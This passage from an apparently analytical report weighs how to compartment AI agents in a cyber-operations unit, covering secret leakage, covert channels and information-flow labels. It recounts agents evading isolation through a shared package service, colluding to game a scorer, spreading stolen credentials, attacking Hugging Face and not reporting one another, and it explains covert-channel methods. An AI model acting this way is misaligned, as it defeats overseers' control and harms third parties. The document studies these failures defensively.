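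Asif and Mohammadi Amiri prove that if each agent's output leaks at most ε bits about that agent's secret, the output of a chain of N agents leaks at most (2ᴺ − 1)ε bits in total. With five agents and 0.1 bits each, the limit is 3.1 bits, about six times the sum of the individual leaks. They interpret this as amplification, in which small leaks early in the chain grow at each step.

The limit is correct but much higher than it needs to be. Write O for an agent's output, S for its secret, and number the agents from 1 to N. The leakage from the last output can be split into two parts:

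I(O_N; S_1, …, S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S_1, …, S_{N−1} | S_N).

The first part is what the output reveals about the last agent's secret, which is at most ε. The second is what it reveals about the earlier secrets to someone who already knows the last one. Under the paper's assumptions, the last agent learns about the earlier secrets only from the output it received, so the second part cannot exceed what that output leaked. Applying the same argument to each earlier agent gives a total limit of Nε, or 0.5 bits for five agents. Leaks can therefore add up, but the mathematics gives no reason to expect them to double at each step.

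This is more encouraging for compartmentation than the original limit, but it also assumes that earlier secrets reach an agent only through other agents' output. In the ministry operation, the letters, the credentials and the exploit all concern one mail server, so an agent could find traces of another agent's secret in its own material even if the other agent's output revealed nothing.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also ran chains of two to five small models, mainly on medical and financial questions. For the largest model on the medical questions, the estimated leakage, averaged over the agents, rose from 0.49 in a chain of two to 1.05 in a chain of five. The theorem concerns the last output rather than this average, so the experiment does not show whether total leakage doubles.

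The researchers then trained the agents with a penalty for leakage. In the chain of five, the average fell to 0.14, and an adversary trying to guess the secrets failed 70 percent of the time, up from 21 percent. The share of ordinary questions that the chain answered correctly fell from 87 to 81 percent, which may be an acceptable loss. However, the secrets in these tasks were things like encoded private prompts and internal routing information, and it is unclear whether the same training would hide a ministry's name from a much more capable model.

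### Fragments held by different agents

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested what happens when one agent collects pieces of information from several others. In one example, the first agent has a table of customer numbers and names, the second has a list of purchases, and the third has insurance claims. Together these reveal that a named man with no diagnosed heart condition is monitoring his heart, which none of the three sources reveals alone.

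In each of 119 scenarios, an attacking agent built on Qwen3-32B questioned the other agents in turn. The scenarios included both harmless and sensitive combinations, so agents could not get a good overall score by refusing every question.

Patil and colleagues compared several defences. In one, which they call theory of mind, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and what it may be trying to find out. In another, the agents pool their records of questions and answers and vote on each new question. A single vote can block it. The table compares these two defences with agents that only reason step by step about each question.

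| Model of the questioned agents | Defence | Sensitive combinations blocked | Harmless combinations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning only | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| | Joint vote | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning only | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| | Joint vote | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning only | 70.5% | 63.6% |
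| | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| | Joint vote | 88.0% | 66.3% |

Theory of mind blocked the most in these comparisons, but with Qwen and Gemini it also stopped more than a tenth of the harmless combinations from succeeding. The joint vote blocked slightly less and does not seem to have reduced useful work.

However, agents in a compartmented unit can vote sensibly only if they share a record of what the questioner has asked and learned, which lets each agent see beyond its own compartment. Both defences also require a list of the combinations to protect. An instruction never to let anyone connect the shipping ministry with a certain exploit would reveal to every agent that the two belong to the same operation. A separate guard could hold the list and the record instead, but the unit would then have to trust the guard with both.

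These results concern capability only. The researchers gave the attacking agent a correct plan for collecting the fragments to estimate the most that could leak. An agent in a real operation would first have to realise that the fragments belonged together and find out who had them.

### Inference without a request

In the experiments by Patil and colleagues, Staab and colleagues, and Treutlein and colleagues, somebody asked for the hidden fact. A unit also needs to know whether an agent will work out a secret without being asked, while doing another task. Qiao and colleagues come closest to testing this.

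They created 1,000 synthetic tasks in which an agent has to combine results from two to five tools. Each result contains something the task requires and a fragment of a private conclusion that it does not. In their introductory example, an assistant preparing an expense report sees a restaurant charge, a lunch appointment, the contact card of a competitor's recruiter, and a search about non-compete agreements. It infers that the user may be looking for another job and mentions this in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

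Six models completed 98.0 percent of the tasks on average and disclosed the private conclusion in 88.6 percent. The disclosure rate was 78.7 percent when the conclusion required two fragments and 93.4 percent when it required five. Additional fragments seem to have made the deduction more obvious in these tasks. The rate was still 82.3 percent in the one-third of tasks whose wording gave the fewest hints.

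Qiao and colleagues warn that these figures do not estimate how often agents do this in practice. They designed every task so that the deduction was possible and the agent had to consult all of the relevant tools to finish its work. In a real operation, the fragments may be far apart and buried in irrelevant material. But the experiment is good evidence that models combine fragments without being told to look for a secret.

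The experiment also measured disclosure, which differs from inference because an agent may deduce a secret without revealing it. When four of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the private conclusion appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 11.0 percent of the runs. A user worried only about an embarrassing report might not mind this, but for a unit it defeats the purpose of the compartment, because the agent now has the secret and could use or leak it later.

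The same distinction limits the remedies that Qiao and colleagues tested, which teach an agent to leave a conclusion out of its answer but do not necessarily stop it from reaching the conclusion. When models reasoned in writing, the most effective instruction to disclose only what the task required left the rate at 69.8 percent. In a separate test without written reasoning, further training of one model lowered the rate from 78.4 to 64.8 percent, while task completion fell only from 98.8 to 97.4 percent.

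Agents also infer things about their own situation. In the incidents that Anthropic reviewed, Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was real, while Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, though nobody had asked either model to check.

These cases show that a unit cannot assume an agent will believe what it reads about its situation, though they do not establish how often models recognise a test. If the unit tests its agents on invented operations, some may realise that the operations are invented, as GPT-6 Astra may have done in AISI's tests.

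Compartments may also make mistakes like Mythos 5's more likely, because an agent that lacks the facts may guess and then treat the guess as established. If the exploit agent wrongly concludes that the target is a bank, it might prepare for a bank's usual defences and make the exploit less reliable, even if the unit has kept the ministry's name secret. The agent should therefore label its guesses when it reports to the planner, although this may reveal that it has been thinking about the target.

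### Making inference harder

A unit cannot stop a capable model from reasoning, but it can give the model less to reason from.

The easiest way to do this is to remove details that the agent does not need. The time zone and the language of the error messages may not affect the exploit, so the unit can delete them with little loss. The unit can also make necessary details less exact. If it tells the exploit agent only which family of programs the ministry's mail software belongs to, that clue might give 1 bit of information instead of 3. Together with the sector and the language, it would narrow the target to four organisations instead of one. But the agent would have to make the exploit work on every program in the family, or accept that it might fail on the one the ministry uses.

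A unit can also replace names. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how removing them affects leakage and accuracy. The agents answered chains of questions by searching public web pages and a fictional company's private documents. A second model saw only the web searches and tried to deduce the company's private information. A small model trained to protect this information leaked some of it in 6.5 percent of runs and answered whole chains correctly in 58.1 percent. Removing all names from its web searches as well reduced leakage to 1.1 percent and success to 52.6 percent.

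The second model was told to look for private information, so this result also reflects how capable that model is. On the same 100 chains, the usual observer found leaks in 7.3 percent of the trained agent's runs, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 14.3 percent. A unit that tests its material with today's model should expect a later one to deduce more from the same notes.

An obvious code name is safer than a realistic false name, which can lead an agent to someone unconnected with the operation, as happened with Opus 4.7. But if the unit always uses the same code name for the ministry, an agent can collect clues under that name for months. Changing the code name for every task has a different drawback, because the agent may not realise that it solved the same problem last week.

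Decoys leave the true clues in place and add false possibilities. The unit could give the exploit agent eight server configurations to work on, one real and seven invented. If all eight seem equally likely, the agent still needs 3 bits of information to identify the real one. It also has to do eight times the work, although the extra computing time may matter little to the unit. But a model that recognises six of the invented configurations has only two candidates left, and a model that can tell when it is being tested would presumably be better at recognising decoys. The invented servers should also exist only in the laboratory, so that the agent cannot attack somebody by mistake.

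Limits on the number of queries are easy to enforce, but they don't account for how much each query reveals. Five yes-or-no answers can give away at most 5 bits of a 10-bit secret, but a single prose answer could give away all 10. Gurung and colleagues found that their privacy-trained model made more web searches than the original (5.1 per chain, compared with 3.8) but leaked in fewer runs (6.5 percent, compared with 34.0 percent). It had learned to leave out revealing details, such as the company's name.

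A record of earlier queries helps only if it is used well. Patil and colleagues gave such a record to agents that already had a list of sensitive combinations. GPT-5 then blocked 92.1 percent of these combinations, up from 75.9 percent, but the rate for Qwen3-32B fell from 35.8 to 29.8 percent. Fixed rules based on what an agent has already seen would not depend on the model's judgement.

The unit can also stop clues from building up by replacing the agent regularly. Suppose the exploit agent picks up clues worth 5 bits in a week and 10 bits in a month. If the unit started a new instance with an empty memory each week, no instance would narrow the list much below 32 organisations. However, each one would have to learn the server's peculiarities again. The unit could avoid this by passing on the previous instance's notes, but these may contain the same clues.

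## How agents meant to be separate can share information

Replacing an agent every week keeps clues from building up only if the old instance cannot leave anything for the new one. Compartments have a similar weakness, because an agent that cannot deduce a secret may still receive it from an agent in another compartment, and premise 4 then fails just as completely. To prevent this, a unit has to find every path between its agents, including paths nobody built for communication.

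### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have studied such paths for more than fifty years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can pass information only to its caller, the person or program using it. A customer who gives confidential data to an untrusted program has reason to worry because, as Lampson noted, a leak generally leaves no sign.

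One of Lampson's examples uses file locks. Many systems do not let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. A program with read-only permission can therefore send a signal by opening a file or leaving it closed. A second program learns whether the file is open by trying to write to it. Lampson observed that the lock then works like a shared yes-or-no value that one program sets and the other tests.

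A covert channel is a path that carries information between parties although nobody built or authorised it for that purpose. Any shared resource can become one if one party can change it and another can observe the change. The resource may be storage, such as a log or a temporary file, or timing, such as how busy a processor is.

In the shipping ministry operation, the exploit agent and the translator might run on the same computer. If the exploit agent can signal one bit a minute, it can send 10 bits in ten minutes, enough to pick one organisation out of 1,024. Other programs on the computer would interfere with the signal, but interference only slows the channel down. If the translator misreads a fraction p of the bits at random, the most that the channel can reliably carry per signal is

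C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If one bit in ten is misread, C is about 0.53, and 10 bits take roughly 19 minutes to send. If four in ten are misread, C falls to about 0.03, and the same message takes nearly six hours. The unit would have to make the signal completely random (p = 0.5) to close the channel.

The slowness of such a channel protects long secrets much better than short ones. At one bit a minute, a 50-kilobyte exploit would take about nine months to send, and the ministry's letters would take far longer. The name of a target or a short password would take less than a working day. A unit that cannot close every slow channel should therefore worry most about its shortest secrets.

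Closing the channels can slow a system down. Steven Lipner argued in 1975, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, that a system could close ordinary storage channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed to slow it unreasonably. Stopping timing signals would require giving each program a clock that depended only on that program's own activity. A unit with five agents could more simply buy a separate computer for each. But the agents may still share a network, a supplier of software updates or the machines that run the model, and all of them report to the planner.

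### The message board

The best evidence that agents will find and use such channels comes from the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but all of them could install software from the same package service, which OpenAI ran internally so that the agents would not need to contact outside suppliers.

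*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. For the investigation, two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

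The practice had begun in May, during training. OpenAI traced it to an agent whose task depended on a file it could not reach. The agent reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to add their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login to the service, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

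OpenAI had several chances to notice the communication. One of its teams saw agents using the board in late May. In June, responders linked an alert to agents using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity took the service down on 4 July, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and stopped giving new agents the shared login. Leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise how significant the communication was, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

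Within a day, agents were communicating through the new copy by a different method. A few hours later, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a second board and asked for ideas. This board became the main one, and three hours after the agent's first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand times. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents needed only the permissions required to install software. OpenAI therefore could not have closed this channel through least privilege without removing a tool that the agents needed for their work.

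The agents used the board to divide up their work. Most aimed to make the automated scorer accept impossible tasks as solved. One agent that was running out of time passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the new agent then directed work by hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results only the others could use. Agents could therefore contribute to a project that continued after they stopped running.

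This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents sought private data that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board, which made them immediately available to every agent that read it. Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14.

The next morning the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose files. A second agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent took part. The attackers reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems and several of its private code repositories before the company shut them out on 13 July. Most of the attackers had stopped running the day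 before, and the investigators could not establish why.

The spread of credentials matters most for compartments. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. An access list that recorded only what OpenAI had given this agent would not have included the credential, so an investigator who relied on that list after a leak would have cleared the agent.

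The agents rarely restrained or reported one another. Many recognised that the attack was outside their orders. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part. They searched all their transcripts and found three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent alerted one. A service that relies on people to report suspicious colleagues cannot assume that agents will do the same.

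### How far the incident carries over

OpenAI separated the agents to measure what each could do, not to keep secrets from any of them. The incident therefore shows that agents will open a channel and share what they find, but it is weaker evidence that they would pass on material they had been explicitly ordered to keep secret. The agents also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that its production software and instructions can reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

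OpenAI also launched an unusually large number of agents, tens of thousands, so at least one was likely to do even something rare. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of starting a message board, 20,000 agents would start about twenty on average. A single operation with five agents would have only a 0.5 percent chance of producing one, but a unit runs many operations. Over 200 operations of that size, the chance of at least one message board rises to 63 percent. Another agent would still have to find the message, which is easier if the operations share a service that nobody clears out between them.

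Many of the tasks were impossible, which gave the agents a strong reason to look for help. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned.

Compartments can make a task impossible by accident, so the incident is relevant even to a competent unit that would not knowingly give its agents impossible tasks. The first note in May came from an agent that needed a file it did not have, and the agent that maintains the ministry exploit would be in the same position if the mail server changed and nobody told it the new version. The unit withheld the information on purpose, but the agent may see only an obstacle. A unit can reduce the temptation to work around the compartment by letting agents report that they lack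 something and accepting "I could not finish" as an answer. These reports would also help the operation by showing the planner that a brief was too narrow.

Training also contributed. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and the main model in the attack was a research model it had trained for persistence and teamwork. In some training runs, agents had used improvised channels when the official tool was switched off, and the training had rewarded this. A unit could choose a model with a different training history, but it would need to know that model's history, and OpenAI itself reconstructed much of its own model's history only after the attack.

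The existence of the board and the approximate number of messages are much more certain than any account of why particular agents acted as they did. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They found several errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

A unit that wants real separation should take the incident as a warning about ordinary shared services more than about subtle timing signals. The agents' messages were mostly readable text that anyone looking in the right place could have seen. A unit should first give each compartment its own package store, logins and storage, then check what the agents can still both change and observe. It should also treat the first stray note as a breach. OpenAI cleared the board in July but left the agents with a shared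 service, and the agents replaced the board within a day.

### Secrets that travel in ordinary messages

Agents can also spread a secret through messages they are supposed to send. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) tested how this depends on which agents in a team can talk to each other. They used 485 scenarios involving corporate, financial, health or legal data, each with a secret and rules about who could have it. They ran every scenario first with the two original agents and then with larger teams, in which the added agents had no permission to receive the secret.

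The table gives the share of scenarios in which the secret reached at least one of the added agents. The model was Qwen3-32B, and the ranges cover runs with and without a simulated attacker.

| Layout | Secret reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 0% |
| One coordinator and six workers | 34.4–38.6% |
| Four, seven or ten agents that can all talk to one another | 43.1–47.8% |
| Two-level hierarchy of seven agents | 49.9–52.2% |

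The zero in the first row holds by definition, because a team of two has no added agents. In the other rows, a secret reached agents that had no right to it in a third to a half of the scenarios. In most of these cases nobody was trying to obtain it. One agent included it in a request or handover, and the recipient passed it on.

The share of scenarios with an unauthorised disclosure anywhere in the system, including in logs and tools, was between 60.6 and 62.8 percent in every layout. A unit that only counted leaks would have concluded that all the layouts were equally safe. It also has to record who received each secret, because the difference between one extra recipient and six may matter a great deal in an operation.

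Adding agents created new exposure with every model tested, but the amount depended more on the model than on the layout, so this table alone is not enough to choose a layout. When Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated the test with other models, the secret reached an added agent in 57.1 to 65.8 percent of scenarios with GPT-5-mini and 9.3 to 11.5 percent with Gemini-3.7-Flash. The hierarchy was clearly the worst layout for Qwen3-32B but not for the other models.

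The software that connects the agents also made a large difference. In scenarios without an attacker, the hierarchy exposed the secret to an added agent 49.9 percent of the time with LangGraph, which the researchers used for the main test, and 24.7 percent of the time with AutoGen, another widely used program. When the secret could reach the added agents only through an intermediary, it did so in 60.3 percent of cases with LangGraph and 2.8 percent with AutoGen. A likely reason is that LangGraph keeps a shared record that later agents can consult, whereas with AutoGen the secret spreads only if agents repeat it in each new message, and they often leave it out.

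A shared record also helped Incalmo's planner succeed, but a record that reliably passes on clues will also pass on secrets. With AutoGen, secrets stayed with the agents that held them, partly because the agents were poor at passing on information, which would also hurt an operation.

In the hierarchy, Gemini-3.7-Flash rarely forwarded structured items such as account numbers and dates of birth (0 to 3.7 percent, depending on the type), but it forwarded confidential strategies in 27.6 percent of cases and internal notes in 36.4 percent. Nobody seems to have tested whether this pattern holds for cyber operations. If it does, a model might protect a password but mention in passing why the government is interested in the ministry. The reason for an operation can be its most damaging secret, even though it looks less like a secret than a password does.

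Ogundoyin and Ikram used office data rather than an intelligence service's secrets, and a model might be more careful with material marked top secret. They also found no confirmed case in which agents pieced a secret together from harmless fragments, unlike Patil and colleagues, whose attacking agent set out to do this. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's tests, secrets spread because an agent stated them outright. Rules about which messages an agent may send could in principle stop that, but they would not stop a covert channel that the people who wrote them did not know about.

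### Why copies of one model weaken the division

People in separate compartments who want to betray an operation together have to find each other, establish trust and agree on how to communicate, and any of them may report the others. Each of these steps may be easier for copies of one model.

In the Hugging Face incident, the first message on the main board was so short that an outsider would struggle to understand it, yet other agents often understood messages like this at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have had an implicit common context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, apparently without the second having seen the first. If copies tend to think of the same solution, they have less need to agree in advance on how to read a signal, which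 would make even Lampson's file lock more useful to them.

Copies may also decide to break their orders for the same reason. The earlier calculation about pairs of agents assumed the extreme case that either all of the agents go wrong or none does. A more realistic case is three agents whose behavior is strongly but not perfectly correlated. In the ministry operation, telling the ministry who broke in, how and why requires information from three compartments, so three agents would have to defect, meaning deliberately break their orders and combine what they have.

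The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of defecting and the three are independent, the chance that all of them do is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that the first agent still has a 1 percent chance, but each of the others follows it with probability 0.9. The chance becomes

0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, or 0.81 percent.

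That is 8,100 times as high, and close to the 1 percent risk from a single agent that holds all three compartments, so the division would do little to prevent this harm. If any of the three agents could start and the others would then follow, the chance rises to about 2.4 percent, which makes the divided team more dangerous than the single agent.

If one agent defects, the others might too, for either of two reasons. The first agent may persuade them, as some agents did on the message board by assigning work or pressing others to keep promises. Isolation prevents this because the agents have no channel between them. A flaw in the shared weights could also lead all three to defect separately when they meet the same kind of situation. Isolation does not prevent that, but it can still keep them from combining their material afterwards.

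It is hard to tell which reason mattered more in July. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could be counted under several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications carefully. The figures suggest that most agents joined because they had the same goal, but the agents would not have known about the opportunity without the board.

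The 90 percent participation rate does not measure the same thing as the 0.9 in the calculation, because it covers only the 533 agents that had already found the board and spent hours on it. Those agents were probably more willing than average to break the rules. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board. There was also no comparison group of unrelated models, so nobody can tell how much of the cooperation came from sharing weights and how much from working on the same problem.

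### Different models for different compartments

A unit could try to make joint defection less likely by using a different model in each compartment. If each of the other two agents then followed the first with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, the chance of joint defection in the illustration would fall from 0.81 percent to 0.01 percent, which is still 100 times the figure for independent agents. The infrastructure that Cyber Command is building to swap one company's model for another's would make this easier.

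The benefit depends on how different the models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This is discouraging for a cyber unit, which would want the most capable models.

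Wrong answers on a test differ from defections, and a model's willingness to break orders may depend more on the later stages of its training, which differ between companies. AISI's test on the live internet gives this some support, since Mythos 5 took nearly all of the unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol, from another company, took only a few. Because the models shared this fault to such different degrees, a unit that chose its models at random might gain little from mixing them.

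Different models can also use each other's channels. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, and both used the same board. On 19 July, agents running on a third internal model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and OpenAI reports that they used these to regain administrator access. The earlier agents did not have to recruit the later ones or run at the same time. All three models came from one company, so this is only a partial test of model diversity, but any capable model can read a plain-English note written by another company's model.

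Using different models helps against harms that require agents in several compartments to go wrong, but it also makes it more likely that at least one secret leaks. Five copies of a model that only ever go wrong together are no more likely to leak something than one agent is, whereas five independent agents are almost five times as likely, as calculated earlier. If an operation's main secret is one valuable exploit, the unit would do better to give the compartment that holds it the most trustworthy model it has than to vary the models in the others.

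The unit would also have to test each model separately, and some compartments would get a weaker one. Each additional supplier that runs its own model for the unit may hold records of what passed through it. Using five models is therefore hard to justify for the ministry operation. Two would bring much of the benefit if the unit placed them carefully. The exploit agent and the relay agent could together attack an unauthorised target, so they should run on models from different companies, on separate machines, and share no services. The translator could use either model, since the worst things it can do require only the letters it already has.

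## Enforcing compartments with labels and information-flow rules

Using different models makes agents less likely to fail together, but each agent still decides what to pass on. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain that a unit should not leave access decisions to a model, because one that correctly denies unauthorised access 99 percent of the time still allows it 1 percent of the time, and nobody can prove that the model will always follow a policy. They recommend adding checks outside the model that always give the same answer to the same request.

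Information-flow control is one such check. Software around the model labels each piece of data and enforces rules on where that data, and anything derived from it, may go. It enforces these rules by comparing labels, so it does not have to judge whether a message sounds sensitive.

### Labels and the dominance rule

D. Elliott Bell and Leonard La Padula of the MITRE Corporation published the basic rules in 1973, and Dorothy Denning put them in a more general form in 1976. A label consists of a level, such as secret or top secret, and a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its set contains all of the other's compartments:

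(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

For example, a top-secret label with the exploit and relay compartments dominates a secret label with only the exploit compartment. A top-secret label with no compartments does not dominate that secret label, so the linguist's clearance does not let her open the exploit. If one agent's label has only the exploit compartment and another's has only the letters compartment, neither label dominates the other.

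Two rules follow from this definition:

- Reading: an agent may read an item only if the agent's label dominates the item's.
- Writing: an agent may write to a file, a tool or another agent only if the recipient's label dominates the writer's.

The reading rule works like an ordinary access list. The writing rule stops an agent that is allowed to read the exploit from copying it into a file that the translator can open, which an access list does not do. It also means that a worker with one compartment can always report to a planner with all five, but the planner cannot reply.

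Under Denning's rule for derived data, anything computed from two items gets the higher of their levels and the compartments of both. Some systems express the same idea with lists of permitted readers. In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a label lists the people or agents who may read an item, and text that draws on two items may go only to those on both lists. If four people may open the exploit, six may open the letters, and only the planner is on both lists, then only the planner may read a note that combines the two.

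Labels can also record how far the unit trusts an item. Kenneth Biba proposed in 1977 that untrusted data should not influence actions that require trusted data. The ministry's letters are secret, but they are also untrusted because an official may have planted an instruction in one of them. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tracks both properties. When the system combines two items, the result is at least as secret as the more secret one and no more trusted than the less trusted one.

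### The Chinese Wall

Under these rules somebody decides in advance which compartments each agent may open. In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash described a policy they called the Chinese Wall, which bases access on what a person has already read. It was meant for consultants who advise competing companies. A new consultant may open any bank's files. Once she has opened one bank's files, she can no longer open another bank's, but she can still open an oil company's.

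A cyber unit could apply this policy to compartments that are dangerous together, such as those for the exploit and the relays. If the unit puts these two in one group, a new instance may open either one, and the harness then locks the other. The policy suits agents well because a new instance has not yet read any compartment.

Two agents could get around the wall through a shared file if one copied the exploit into it and the other, which had already read about the relays, opened it. Brewer and Nash therefore restricted writing too. Roughly, a consultant may write to one company's files only if she cannot read another company's confidential ones. When a new instance inherited an old one's notes, the harness would also have to pass on the old one's reading history. Whoever enters the ministry's network needs both the exploit and the relays, so the unit would need an exception to the wall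 at the most dangerous point in the operation.

### How labels accumulate until work stops

Suppose an agent is cleared to read compartments A and B, and its context is empty. Its current label contains no compartments, so it can write to anyone. It then reads a file from A. A language model draws on its whole context when it writes, and nobody can reliably tell which passages influenced a given sentence, so the harness must label everything the agent produces from then on {A}. The agent can still write to a worker cleared only for A.

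Once the agent reads a file from B, it is labeled {A, B} and can no longer write to that worker. It cannot even repeat something it learned from A alone or tell the worker to carry on. The label can gain compartments but not lose them while the agent keeps its context.

In the invented operation, this would soon stop a planner from working. The table assumes that the unit has replaced the human planner with an agent that may read all five compartments, while each worker may read only its own. Everything is top secret, so only the compartments matter.

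| Planner's next step | Result | Planner's label afterwards | Workers it can write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a list of the workers and their jobs | Allowed | None | All five |
| Reads the translator's report that the ministry will replace equipment | Allowed | {data} | Translator |
| Asks the exploit agent whether the exploit will still work | Blocked | {data} | Translator |
| Reads the exploit agent's notes to find out for itself | Allowed | {data, exploit} | None |
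| Tells the relay agent to pause | Blocked | {data, exploit} | None |

After reading from two compartments, the planner cannot give an order to any worker. It can write only to a person cleared for both, and that person would have to relay every order. The last order is a single word and quotes nothing from the letters. But the planner would not have sent it without reading them, so the order could reveal to the relay agent that something in the operation has changed.

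The planner could avoid the blocks by sending all its briefs before it reads anything, but then it could not respond to the workers' reports. It could start a new instance with an empty context for each order, but that instance would not know what to order. The unit could also let the relay agent read both the letters and the exploit. The order would then go through, but a few such changes would undo the division between compartments.

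The remaining option is declassification, which here means deciding that a particular fact may leave its compartment under a less restrictive label. For example, if the exploit agent needs to know the mail server's version, and that version comes from the agent that studies the network, it must be declassified before the exploit agent can receive it.

### Measuring the loss

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measures this accumulation, known as label creep, in a simulation with no language models and only two labels, sensitive and not sensitive. The researchers divided tasks, most of them 20 tool calls long, among several agents. They counted the calls that returned sensitive data or came after an agent had been exposed to some, and treated these as lost usefulness because a strict policy might block them. The study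 does not test whether secrets leak.

The loss grows so quickly because the label applies from the first sensitive call onward. If one agent makes 20 calls in a row and a random one returns sensitive data, the label covers about half of the calls on average. With four sensitive calls, the first comes at position 4.2 on average, and the label covers an average of 84 percent.

Dividing the calls among more agents reduces the loss because each agent has its own context. In the simulation, the loss fell as the number of agents rose from 5 to 20. It also fell when a few dedicated agents handled the sensitive calls, which suggests that compartments could help.

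The team's layout also mattered. The researchers compared several layouts with an ideal one that had direct links wherever the task required them. In a star layout, all messages pass through one coordinator, which picks up the label of whatever it forwards and spreads it further. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal. The ministry operation is a star because it has a single planner. Direct links between all the agents would avoid this loss, but the unit would have more links to monitor: 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty.

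Even the ideal layout became less useful, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design cannot replace declassification. The simulation does not show how much real work a policy would block, since some calls made under a sensitive label are harmless.

### Planners that do not read the data

A planner's label stays small if the planner never reads the labelled data. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but receives only trusted instructions, while a quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools.

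CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, builds on this idea. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the planner turns the user's request into a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result under a name, with a record of where it came from and who may read it. The planner can use the name in its program but does not see the value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against the policy.

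In the ministry operation, the planner could write a program that opens the newest letter, has the quarantined model find the mail software named in it, and sends the answer to the exploit agent. No data from the letter would reach the planner, so its label would stay empty and it could keep giving orders. But the interpreter would label the answer as coming from the letters, which the exploit agent may not read, and would block the message. CaMeL protects the planner from label creep, but someone still has to decide whether a fact may cross between compartments.

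CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the whole program before any of it runs. It works out the possible paths through the program and tests them against rules about the order of events. A unit could require, for example, that every path include a "proceed" from the agent that watches for other operations before any step that enters the network. If a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT gives the planner a failing path so that the planner can repair the program.

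Fides, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets its planner decide one step at a time. The system shows the planner results that would not change the planner's label and hides the others in named variables. The planner can query a quarantined model about a hidden value, and the model's answer must fit a fixed format.

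Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether the right steps depend on the hidden data. Passing each new letter to the translator takes the same steps whatever the letters contain. But the steps for responding to news of replacement equipment depend on the content, so a planner that never reads the contents of its variables cannot do that task.

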